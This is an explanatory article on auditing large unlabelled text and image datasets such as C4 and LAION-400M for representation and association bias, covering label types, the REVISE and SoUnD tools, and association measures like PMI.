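# Auditing unlabelled datasets for bias

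## Datasets, labels and the kinds of bias an audit looks for

A bias audit systematically inspects a dataset to find out which groups of people appear in it, how the texts or images portray them, and what a machine-learning model might learn from it. The dataset's makers or outsiders may carry it out. An auditor normally begins with labels, which are judgements that somebody has recorded about each item, such as that a photograph shows a woman or that a comment is an insult. Companies build today's large models from huge collections of text and images (corpora) that come mostly from automated copying of the web, and most of the items in them have no labels.

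### How models learn, with labels and without

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples paired with the right answers, which are called labels. ImageNet, the best-known labelled collection, grew out of 3.2 million photographs that more than 49,000 online workers sorted by the object in them. To train a program to tell horses from cows, a developer feeds it a photograph, compares its prediction with the label, and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly so that the right answer would have scored higher. After many passes over the collection, the result is a classifier, a model that assigns each new item to one of a fixed list of categories. Labels cost far more than photographs because a person has to look at every item.

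Pretraining doesn't require labels, because a language model learns to predict the next word in a text and the text itself supplies the answer. If "she" follows "the nurse said" far more often than "he" does in the corpus, training pushes the model towards "she", because that guess is right more often. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) observed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this approach gives developers a reason to collect ever larger corpora, and that the biggest models of the time already learned from a substantial part of the public internet.

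Models that handle both pictures and words learn from pairs of images and captions. They follow the design of CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so items with similar content lie close together. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

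Such a model can serve as a classifier without any labelled examples. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, set out the procedure. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a cow", and the program assigns the image to whichever sentence lies nearest:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

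Here $x$ is the image, $t_c$ is the sentence for category $c$, $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks, and sim is cosine similarity. Nobody retrains the model for the task, so developers have no stage at which to correct skewed associations it learned from the web pairs, and any such associations reach the user directly.

### Four things that people call labels

An auditor who uses the word "label" loosely, as people do, will misjudge which questions a dataset can be used to answer. A photograph of a surgeon on a hospital's website illustrates the problem.

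| What people call a label | Example for this photograph | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Category of the item | "operating theatre" | A worker or a classifier choosing from a fixed list |
| Annotation about a person in it | A box around the surgeon, marked "woman" | A worker or a model judging by appearance |
| Metadata | Web address, height and width in pixels | The website and the scraping software |
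| Accompanying text | "Our award-winning team" | Whoever built the web page |

Strictly, only the category and the annotation about the surgeon are labels, because in both cases someone or something examined the photograph and recorded a judgement. A dataset may give every picture a category, such as the name of an object, but have no annotations about the people shown. For a question about gender, that dataset is effectively unlabelled.

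Annotations about people normally record perceived gender or race, meaning how someone looks to a viewer or a model, and the person may identify differently. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used models to assign such labels across a very large image collection. They stress that the results rest on visual cues alone and support statements about the dataset as a whole, never about an individual. A label that a model assigns in this way is an inferred label.

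Metadata is information about an item other than its content, and it can be hard to separate from labels. LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million images with captions, includes a table of each image's web address, dimensions, Creative Commons licence if it has one, and a score for how well the image and caption match. The table also tags images unsuitable for viewing at work. CLIP produced these tags, so they are inferred labels among the metadata. The makers supplied nothing comparable for the people in the images.

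The most tempting substitute for labels is the accompanying text. Alt text is the short description that a web page attaches to an image, chiefly for readers who cannot see it, and scraped datasets use it as the caption. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 survey of vision-language models, counts such text as weak metadata and reproduces a typical example, which gives a musician's name, the festival where he is performing, the town and the date. It is weak because whoever wrote it was not answering a fixed question about every picture. The picture shows a man, but the alt text does not contain the word "man", so a count of captions containing that word would miss him.

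"Unlabelled" also differs from "unstructured". Data is structured when it sits in fixed fields, as in a spreadsheet, and unstructured when it does not, as with essays or photographs. ImageNet's photographs are unstructured but labelled, while a bank's table of transactions in which nobody has marked the fraudulent ones is structured but unlabelled. LAION-400M combines a structured table of addresses and sizes with the unstructured images it points to. The distinction matters because an auditor can sort and count the structured part immediately, whatever the state of the labels.

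### The open corpora that auditors study

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly copies and archives web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, names the Common Crawl archive as one of the main sources of training text. According to Common Crawl, the archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Developers rarely train on the archive unfiltered, and their choice of filters largely determines what a corpus contains.

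C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English text that researchers at Google made from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive. Dodge and colleagues report that the researchers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, and whole documents with fewer than five sentences. They kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English, and removed any page containing a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This left about 365 million of 1.1 billion English documents, each the text of a single web address. The remaining documents contain about 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the filters kept a third of the documents but only about a ninth of the text. Google had published the scripts for making C4 but not the corpus itself. Running the scripts cost thousands of dollars,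 so Dodge and colleagues put a copy of the corpus online for anyone to download.

LAION-400M is the counterpart for images. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it in 2021 because companies had assembled image-text collections of this size and released none of them. CLIP's own 400 million pairs are a case in point. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI gathered them by searching for about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs for each, and never published the result. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, explain how they went about theirs:

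- They went through Common Crawl's records for every image with alt text and downloaded the images.
- They discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image, along with duplicates.
- They computed CLIP embeddings for image and text and dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose after looking at examples.
- They used the same embeddings to filter out illegal content.

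About 413 million pairs remained. LAION selected this public dataset with CLIP, a model whose training data is private, so the collection reflects which pairs CLIP scored as good matches. LAION distributes web addresses and leaves users to download the images, some of which disappear from the web. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that recovered 90.7 per cent of the pairs. LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, its larger successor. LAION released a cleaned version of LAION-5B in August 2024.

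Auditors often use C4 and LAION-400M because they are available, but neither is recent. *UltraX* (2026), a paper on refining training text, uses the open corpora FineWeb, Ultra-FineWeb, AICC and RedPajama-v2, which has about 30 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with an emphasis on Korean, lists Nemotron-CC v2.1 as the source of much of the model's English web text and FineWeb2 as a source for other languages. For images and captions, the LAION family remains the most common choice. CommonPool and its filtered version, DataComp, are alternatives with up to 12.8 billion pairs. For video, *LAION-BVD* (2026) provides 13 million hours of open data.

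Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading commercial models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into tiers by what a company releases. Users of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok get only access to the model. Users can download Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, but the developers disclose only part of the training data. OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are downloadable and come with their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

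New laws have changed this only a little. They require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but even a full and honest summary would not let an auditor count what is in the data. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on developers of general-purpose models, and the authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80, many of them vague or incomplete. California has required a similar summary since the start of 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that the statements published so far do not let readers compare how the data might affect different populations.

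Findings about C4 or LAION-400M can therefore be extended to commercial models only by inference. The inference has some basis because many corpora draw on Common Crawl, but each company applies its own filters and adds licensed, private and machine-written material that nobody outside the company has seen.

### What auditors look for

Representation bias means that some groups appear much more or much less often than a stated reference share. Dodge and colleagues estimated, for example, that C4 has 3.4 per cent as many pages from servers in India as from servers in the United States, although India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. The auditor has to state the reference because different references can give opposite results. If 40 per cent of the people in a set of photographs of engineers are women, women are under-represented against the general population and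 over-represented against the profession in most countries, and both comparisons are valid.

Association bias is the tendency of a group to appear with some content, such as crime words, more often than its overall share of the dataset predicts. It can occur even when that overall share is what it should be. Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the people in a collection. If gender and setting were unrelated, women would also make up about 40 per cent of the people in kitchens. If they make up 60 per cent, they appear there one and a half times as often as expected. In LAION-400M, for example, Girrbach and colleagues found a link between crime-related content and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern. The definition is purely statistical, so it also covers skews that mirror the world outside the dataset. An auditor who claims that a skew is harmful has to argue for that separately.

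A single item can be a problem if it contains hateful or sexual content about a group. A page that calls for violence against a religious minority is hateful regardless of how often that minority appears elsewhere in the corpus. Sexual content is a similar concern when it is linked to a group's name, as when alt text containing a word for a queer identity is paired with pornography. Such content may also be unevenly distributed, so an auditor may check whether it involves one group more than others.

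Unequal performance means that a trained model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Auditors look for it because skewed data is one possible cause. The standard example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to tell blonde hair from other colours. Blonde men are the rarest combination of hair colour and gender in the set, and models typically misclassify them most often. Sarridis and colleagues measure unequal performance with worst-group accuracy, the lowest share of correct answers for any group.

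An overall average can completely hide differences in accuracy between groups. Another test grouped images by combinations of car type, background and nearby object, such as a country car in a city street beside a traffic light. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1 and 83.0 per cent, scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on their worst groups. Tests like these need labels only for the test images. A developer can therefore learn that a model performs poorly on images of blonde men without knowing how blonde men appear in the web images it was trained on.

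## What an auditor loses when labels are missing

An auditor of a labelled dataset usually starts by counting the items under each label, breaking the counts down by group and looking for imbalances. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) argue in *SoUnD Framework* that audits of large web collections, which they call "unstructured", are less robust and less systematic than audits of labelled datasets, "in part because labels provide a crucial pointer" to the features worth checking. If a set of photographs has no "occupation" column, for example, the auditor has to think of occupation unprompted and then find a way to measure it.

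Dataset makers are advised to document, for instance, who wrote the texts they collect. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found such advice "not easily applicable" to web text, because a scraped page often has no information about its author. Even the date of writing is often impossible to recover. Makers of web collections therefore seldom document them thoroughly, and an outside auditor may have neither labels nor a description to work from.

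### A labelled audit with REVISE

When labels exist, an auditor can do a lot with REVISE, a free tool from Princeton University that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) designed for image datasets. The user loads the images and any annotations that come with them, and the program computes many statistics and ranks the unusual ones. The user then decides which of those matter. Each of the program's three kinds of analysis requires its own kind of annotation.

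The object analysis requires the name of each object and, for some statistics, a box drawn around it. Wang and colleagues ran it on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. Using names alone, they could show that people appear in 43 per cent of the images that contain food, but in 15 per cent of those with broccoli and 55 per cent of those with cake. With boxes, they could also sort all objects by how much of the image each one fills, then divide them into five groups with equal numbers of objects. The group of largest objects contained 77 per cent of the aeroplanes, compared with 20 per cent of objects overall, because the collection has few pictures of distant aeroplanes in the sky. A model trained on COCO may therefore be worse at recognising aeroplanes that look small in the image.

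For the person analysis, somebody must have labelled the people by gender, skin tone or another attribute. The program can then compare how the groups appear, including whether people are using an object or merely standing near it. It estimates this from the boxes:

$$\text{dist} = \frac{\text{distance between the centres of person and object}}{\sqrt{\text{area}_{\text{person}} \times \text{area}_{\text{object}}}}$$

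Dividing by the areas makes a rough allowance for depth, since things that look small are probably far from the camera, and a short gap between them in the picture is a longer one in the room. In OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often men and women appear with a church organ or similar instrument, but the distances did differ. The men were typically playing the organ, while many of the women were just in the same room. The measure is crude, and in a hand-checked test on six kinds of object, it separated "using" from "not using" with an accuracy of 67 to 88 per cent. They had chosen the cut-off points on the same examples, which inflates those figures.

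The geography analysis needs a place name or map coordinates for each image. Using a collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries, Wang and colleagues estimated that visitors took most of the pictures in about 47 per cent of the countries. By combining location and skin-tone annotations, they could also show that 85.5 per cent of COCO's images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2 per cent of its images of darker-skinned people come from North America and Europe. A model trained on COCO would therefore learn what darker-skinned people look like mostly from two continents where few of them live.

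If one of these annotations is missing, the user loses every statistic that depends on it. Without gender labels, the program could still measure how far people stand from organs, but it could not compare men with women. *GELDA* (2023) presents a tool that uses models to propose and assign labels, and names REVISE's reliance on existing annotations as a main difference between the two tools.

COCO also lacked some of these labels at first. Earlier researchers had derived gender from the captions, counting an image as male if at least one caption contained "man" and none mentioned "woman". Another team later added skin tone, and a classifier supplied the type of scene. Much of this model audit therefore relies on added labels, which were feasible to produce because COCO is small by today's standards and has several captions for each image.

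### Four uses of a label

A label is useful to an auditor in four ways, and a substitute that works for one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest use of a label is to name something to count. A dataset's list of categories also suggests questions to an auditor, who will think of comparing nurses and surgeons after reading "nurse" and "surgeon" in it.

Labels also divide the data into groups. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that when labels such as race or sex are missing for some people, an audit can no longer establish who benefited from a system or who was harmed. Labels for two attributes also let the auditor check combined groups, such as Black women, for problems that may not show in the figures for race or sex alone. Each group needs enough labelled people to give stable percentages, so Tomar leaves out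 any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data.

An auditor who wants to compare error rates needs a label for the right answer too. Suppose a website uses a classifier to remove insulting comments. The false-positive rate for group $a$ is the share of its harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR}_a = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0,\ A = a)$$

Here $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the classifier flagged the comment, $Y = 0$ means the comment was harmless, and $A$ is the writer's group. If the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 harmless comments by women and 20 of 1,000 by men, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent. The auditor needs to know each writer's group and whether each comment was an insult to calculate these rates.

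*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fairness measures that use only the classifier's output and the group from measures that also use the right answer. Statistical parity needs only the first two, because it requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's comments. Equalized odds requires equal false-positive rates and equal rates of correctly caught insults, so it needs labels for both the group and the right answer. An auditor with only group labels could find that the classifier flags women's comments more often, but could not tell whether it makes more mistakes about them.

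Finally, anyone can inspect the labels themselves, and reading the names of a dataset's categories takes far less time than looking at its images.

### How class names brought down 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2008, researchers at MIT and New York University published 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training object-recognition programs. Their software entered each non-abstract noun from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, into image search engines and filed the results under that noun. After eight months they had 79.3 million pictures in about 75,000 classes, each picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The class names came from this automated search, not from several annotators who agreed on what each picture showed. The accuracy of many of these names is therefore unknown, as Biderman and Scheirer (2020) note in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*.

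WordNet includes slurs, and the software had searched for those as well. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) charted how many pictures the dataset held under some offensive class names, including racial slurs. They wrote that nobody had audited the dataset before. It had been public for twelve years, and more than 1,700 papers had cited the article describing it.

MIT took the dataset offline in the summer of 2020. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reproduces the statement in which the makers apologised, blamed the automated use of WordNet's nouns and asked everyone to delete their copies. They could easily have deleted the offensive classes and kept the rest, but they withdrew the whole dataset because people can barely recognise what such small pictures show, and inspecting 80 million of them "will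 not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed". The class names revealed the problem, but an auditor could not use them to find degrading pictures filed under harmless nouns.

The makers of ImageNet had also taken their categories from WordNet, and in 2009 they removed every term that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) acknowledges that some slurs got through because the definitions did not mark them all. A later review by a group that included members of the ImageNet team found 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people potentially offensive, as *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recounts. Prabhu and Birhane then compared those 1,593 categories with the class names of another collection, Tencent ML-Images, and found at least 315 matches. Once somebody has reviewed a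 list of names, others can check within minutes any dataset that uses the same names.

These cases also show that people may leave readable labels unread for a decade, but an auditor could have found the problem by reading them. LAION-400M has no class names, so an auditor looking for the same problem would have to search some 400 million captions.

### One finding, with labels and without

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 photographs of one person each, and annotators have recorded each person's perceived gender and occupation.

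| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "nurse" | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| All other occupations | 3,680 | 5,320 | 9,000 |
| Whole collection | 4,500 | 5,500 | 10,000 |

Women make up 45 per cent of the people in the photographs but 82 per cent of the nurses, which is 1.8 times the share expected if gender and occupation were unrelated. The auditor finds this with a single database query that calculates the share of women in each occupation. Because the query covers every occupation in the table, the auditor doesn't need to suspect a bias among nurses beforehand.

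Now take the labels away and keep the photographs with their captions. To reach the same finding, the auditor has to put together:

- a list of occupations to check, because there is no column to read them from
- a way to find the nurses, such as a search for "nurse" in the captions or a classifier that recognises them by sight
- a detector that finds each person in a picture, since photographs from the web often show several
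- a rule for deciding which of them is the nurse, when the caption reads "nurse with patient"
- a gender classifier that can also answer "unclear"
- a sample checked by hand, to learn how often each of these components is wrong

Girrbach and colleagues call the lack of demographic annotations "a major barrier" to understanding where models get their biases. They ran an existing person detector on LAION-400M and trained their own gender classifier for it.

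A classifier's errors can distort the quantity the auditor wants to measure. When Girrbach and colleagues compared their gender classifier with human judgements, they found that it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nurses, 820 of them women, a classifier might take the uniform as a sign of a woman and so misread 30 per cent of the men. It would count 54 men as women and report that 87 per cent of the nurses were women, instead of 82. A classifier that misread one nurse in ten at random, whether man or woman, would report 76 per cent. A good average score over the whole collection would hide both problems, so the auditor has to check a sample of nurses to tell whether the result is too high or too low.

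Searching the captions carries a similar risk. If page authors write "nurse" under pictures of women in scrubs and "medical staff" under pictures of men in scrubs, a search for "nurse" will return mostly women, regardless of how many men in scrubs the dataset contains.

### Labels that mislead

Annotators also guess from context. Wang and colleagues searched COCO and 100,000 random images from OpenImages for people whose gender nobody could reliably judge, because the figure covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or software could not find a face. Annotators had still labelled many of these people by gender, choosing male in 69 per cent of these cases in OpenImages and 77 per cent in COCO. The researchers conclude that annotators default to "male" when they cannot tell.

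The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because men are the majority in both collections. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, put the share of male images at 62.9 per cent in OpenImages and 69.2 per cent in COCO. The percentages exceed those shares by only six to eight points, though the comparison is rough because they selected images differently and used a newer set of labels for OpenImages. The breakdown by scene is more suggestive. Among the people who were hard to judge, male labels outnumbered female ones by 4.5 to 1 in outdoor transport scenes but by only 1.2 to 1 in shops and restaurants. Men may really be more common in pictures of traffic, but an annotator who cannot see a face has to rely mostly on the scene. Some of the men an auditor later counts in traffic scenes will therefore be people the annotators assumed were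 male.

Wrong labels can even create a bias where none exists. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to test whether speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked less well for some speakers in India than for others. They recorded 112 students from cities and villages who spoke English as a second language, and hired freelancers to transcribe the recordings. The transcripts served as the right answers. The standard measure is the word error rate:

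$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the human transcript. On the first transcripts, all three products did clearly worse for rural speakers.

The transcribers had caused this gap. The rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected them although their instructions forbade it. Suppose a student says "he go to market yesterday" and the software writes exactly that, but the transcriber has written "he went to the market yesterday". The software is then marked as having replaced one word and dropped another, an error rate of two in six, or 33 per cent, for a perfect transcription. Mishra and Gorana's team restored what the students had actually said in two rounds of corrections, and the difference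 between city and village disappeared. With 112 speakers, the study cannot rule out a small real gap, but it shows that an auditor who trusted the first transcripts would have accused three companies of a bias that came from the transcribers.

Users of a dataset can seldom detect labelling mistakes from the labels alone. Biderman and Scheirer observe that in nearly all common datasets only one person labelled each item, so users can't look for disagreement between annotators as a sign of error. An auditor who uses a classifier instead of annotators expects it to make errors and so has a reason to measure them. People tend not to measure the errors in ready-made labels.

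### What the categories leave out

Labels draw an auditor's attention to what their creators considered worth recording, and away from everything else. Prabhu and Birhane write that a taxonomy "brings some things into existence while rendering others invisible". If the only labels are "man" and "woman", an auditor can't use them to find out how the dataset portrays non-binary people. Díaz and colleagues report the researcher Sara Hooker's broader objection that every evaluation of a dataset depends on earlier decisions about which features to examine, and that those decisions reflect human biases. This applies with or without labels, but in a labelled dataset the annotators' employer made many of those decisions years earlier, often for a purpose unrelated to bias.

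Meister and colleagues measured how much such categories can miss. They trained classifiers to predict an image's gender label after removing most of what the image showed. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "female" image as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen "male" one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When they covered the person with a solid rectangle and left only the background, the classifier still scored 70.8 per cent on COCO and 63.0 per cent on OpenImages. When they reduced each image to three numbers, its average amounts of red, green and blue, the scores were 58.0 and 59.1 per cent. They suggest that many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up and have lighter skin.

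A score of 58 per cent is a weak signal, and an average colour harms nobody by itself. But an audit confined to the annotations would have missed the difference, because no annotator had recorded the colour of the images. Meister and colleagues still needed gender labels to run the experiment. If an auditor knows which group each image belongs to, a program can search for any difference between the groups, including ones nobody thought to name. Labels for objects and scenes don't make this possible on their own. This is a good reason for an auditor with the money to label only one thing to label the groups.

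### Size, secrecy and open-ended use

A labelled dataset can be harder to audit than an unlabelled one if it is kept secret. JFT-300M, an image collection that Google uses internally, has more than 300 million images in some 18,000 categories, but outsiders cannot audit it at all because they can see neither the images nor the labels. Prabhu and Birhane complained in 2020 that nobody had even announced what "JFT" stood for.

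Large datasets are hard to audit even when they have labels. OpenImages has 19,995 labels, which make about 200 million possible pairs. That is far more than anyone could review, so Wang and colleagues used software to sort the labels into a few broad categories. People who checked 50 of the software's choices agreed with 44.

Missing labels are easier to replace in a small dataset than in a large one. At ten seconds per picture, one person could label 10,000 photographs in 28 hours, but the 413 million pairs in LAION-400M would take more than 550 years of full-time work. For some questions, an auditor can avoid most of that work by labelling a sample. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of women in a collection of any size to within about three percentage points. A sample that small doesn't work for rare content. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a nurse, the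 sample will probably contain none, and the auditor would have to go through ten million photographs to find 1,000 nurses. Missing labels are therefore a modest obstacle to measuring how often large groups appear, but a serious one to measuring how a group appears in a particular role.

Some labels may be enough for certain decisions. Tomar simulated fairness audits with US census survey data. Each audit recommended one of five ways of training a model. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods changed the recommendation in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. Repeating the whole audit with every label available and a new random sample changed it more often, in 53.8 per cent. However, Tomar always used the full set of labels to measure the results, so the finding does not extend to an auditor who has no labels to measure with. When the training methods had no group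 labels, some of the five produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, which left fewer distinct models to choose between.

Another obstacle, according to Díaz and colleagues, is that developers can use a model trained on web data for almost anything. The labels in a task-specific dataset usually reveal its purpose. If they mark comments as insulting or harmless, the classifier is likely to do harm by silencing some people and failing to protect others, so the auditor knows which errors to look for. In a web corpus, the same comments may help train a model that later drafts job references, summarises medical notes or writes jokes. A different skew in the corpus would matter for each use, and the auditor would have to choose which skews to look for even if every item had a label.

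## Which questions to ask of an unlabelled corpus

An auditor without labels can work from a written list of questions. Díaz and colleagues see labels as pointers to the features worth checking, and in 2023 they drew up such a list, called SoUnD ("social representation in unstructured data"). It draws on earlier audits of individual datasets and contains 30 analyses for text, images and captioned images. An auditor chooses the ones that suit the dataset and the audit's purpose.

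### Who is in the data, what is in it, and how the two are associated

Eight of the analyses deal with who is in the data. The auditor first checks whether people appear, by detecting faces in images and names, addresses and other personal details in text. The auditor then looks for signs of social identity, such as words for groups, pronouns, slurs, dialect and the apparent gender or age of people in images.

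Another ten deal with what is in the data, regardless of who appears there. Some concern content, such as the topics of the texts or the share of violent images. Others concern origin, including the source websites and countries, publication dates and the amount of duplication.

The remaining twelve combine a finding about people with a finding about content. An auditor might compare the topics of texts that mention Muslims with those of texts that mention Christians, or calculate what share of the images of people of each perceived gender are sexual. An auditor needs these combined analyses to detect association bias.

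Díaz and colleagues designed the list so that an auditor can start with the most general question, whether the data depicts people, and then narrow the search. The questions can become as specific as how Spanish-language medical texts from a particular year portray queer people. Running every combination would produce far more results than anyone could use.

Every analysis has an entry with the same fields. Two of the entries look like this:

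| Field | Pronoun counts | Perceived identity in images |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Count the gendered pronouns | Calculate the share of images that show each group or combination of groups |
| Object analysed | Text | Signals inferred from images |
| Effort | Low | Low |
| Dependencies | A list of pronouns | Classifiers for perceived identity |
| Output | Distribution of pronouns | Share of images for each group |
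| Action | Flag the distribution | Flag how well the data represents each group |

"Effort" is an estimate of time and cost with 2023 tools, and Díaz and colleagues warn that it is probably higher outside English and Western data. Effort doesn't measure reliability. Perceived identity in images counts as low effort because classifiers for it already exist, although published audits cited in the framework found important limitations in them.

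Auditors usually just flag the result, because the right response depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone checking legal compliance may only need to document a skew. A team building a training set could add or remove data, or tag the problematic items so that a model learns to recognise such content without producing it. If the team can't change the data, it can still test the finished model for the same skew.

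### Reading the data directly or relying on a classifier

The "object analysed" field records whether an analysis measures the data directly or relies on a model's output. Counting pronouns only requires matching words, so two auditors with the same word list and corpus will get the same number. An estimate of the share of images showing women depends on which classifier the auditor uses and its mistakes.

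Image auditors can rarely avoid this problem. Of the 30 analyses, only the searches for duplicates and for overlap with other datasets work on the images themselves. To learn anything else about an image, the auditor needs a model to identify what it shows.

A direct count can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. Díaz and colleagues give the example of Hispanic surnames, which are common in both Latin America and the Philippines. An auditor could count them correctly and still not know how many Latin Americans the corpus mentions. Some characteristics, such as religion and many disabilities, may leave nothing visible in an image to count.

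### Two measures of association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a group is associated with a topic. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and the expected number of documents that contain both:

$$\text{PMI}(i,t) = \log \frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents that mention group $i$, $P(t)$ is the share that concern topic $t$, and $P(i,t)$ is the share that do both. If the group and the topic are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and a negative one means less often.

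The other measure is the relative change from the group's baseline share, which is its share of the whole dataset:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{P(i \mid t) - P(i)}{P(i)}$$

$P(i \mid t)$ is the share of documents on the topic that mention the group.

An example corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 2,000 mention a certain group, 50,000 concern crime and 400 do both. Crime accounts for 5 per cent of the corpus, so if the two were unrelated, about 100 of the 2,000 documents mentioning the group would concern crime. The actual number is four times as high. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. With base-2 logarithms it would be 2, so an auditor has to state the base. The group appears in 0.2 per cent of all documents but in 0.8 per cent of those about crime, so the relative change is an increase of 300 per cent.

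Both measures come from the same ratio of 4, so which to use is mostly a matter of convenience. Relative change is easier to explain, while PMI has the same magnitude for an excess and a shortage by the same factor. If only 25 documents did both, a quarter of the expected number, the PMI would be −1.39 and the relative change −75 per cent.

Neither measure shows how many documents it is based on. Suppose the corpus mentions a much smaller group in only two documents, one of them about crime. The expected number about crime is 0.1, so the ratio is 10 and the PMI about 2.30. A list sorted by PMI would place this group above the larger one because of a single document. Auditors should therefore publish the counts too, or leave out groups whose counts fall below some minimum.

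The ratio of 4 also doesn't show what the 400 documents contain. They may describe members of the group as offenders, victims or police officers, and 300 of them may be copies of one news story. Even in this example, 80 per cent of the documents that mention the group have nothing to do with crime. The ratio also depends on the unit of text the auditor counts. A long web page may mention the group in one article and a burglary in another, which would count as an association if the auditor counts by page, but not by sentence.

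### Old age in C4 and queer identities in LAION-400M

Díaz and colleagues tried their list on two open corpora, taking the role of a team that wants to build its own training set from each.

Díaz and colleagues looked at the words and topics most associated with terms for old age in C4. The words included "dementia" and "degeneration". The topics included medical conditions, assisted living, and skin and face care, the last probably because of pages about anti-ageing products. The old-age terms occurred 110,000 times, and the researchers concluded that the corpus underrepresents older age and portrays it in a skewed way.

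The evidence for the skew is stronger than the evidence for the shortage. At most one in 3,300 of C4's documents contains one of these terms for older people, but most web pages have no reason to mention anybody's age. A comparison with terms for younger people would be more informative. Deleting the pages about dementia is among the easiest ways to reduce the skew, but it would make older people even rarer in the data. Collecting or generating other texts about them would avoid this but take more work.

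The trial on LAION-400M looked for words for sexual identities in the captions, classified the text by topic, and classified the images for sexual content. The words most associated with each queer identity were mostly names of other queer identities, and the topics were often sexual. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn", so the captions containing that word are probably a poor guide to how the dataset shows straight people.

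A team training an image generator would normally want to remove sexual content, and Díaz and colleagues agree that few such systems need it. But they warn that filtering it out may remove nearly half the mentions of some identity terms. The model would then have far fewer examples of the people these terms describe. The team could add other images of these people afterwards, or keep the sexual material and tag it.

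Díaz and colleagues call both trials toy examples. They ran only a few of the analyses and did not report how accurate their classifiers were, so readers cannot tell how much of the sexual association comes from classifier errors. The trials are also weak evidence that a question list helps auditors discover anything new, because each topic was chosen in response to earlier research that had reported a similar bias. Díaz and colleagues expect most users to start the same way, from known biases or their institution's policies.

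### Two other ways to describe a dataset in numbers

A year before SoUnD, Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, had proposed describing datasets as a physicist describes objects. They define a data measurement as a number that expresses the size of some property and that anyone can calculate from the data's own contents. They sort existing measurements into five families:

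- distance, such as the cosine similarity of two documents
- density, such as how much information a text packs into a given length
- diversity, such as the variety of a text's vocabulary
- tendency, which covers averages and other typical patterns
- association, which includes PMI

They also borrow a distinction from physics between quantities that grow with the amount of material, such as length, and quantities that do not, such as temperature. In the crime example, doubling the corpus with similar documents would raise the count from 400 to about 800 but leave the ratio at 4. An auditor comparing corpora of different sizes should therefore use the ratio.

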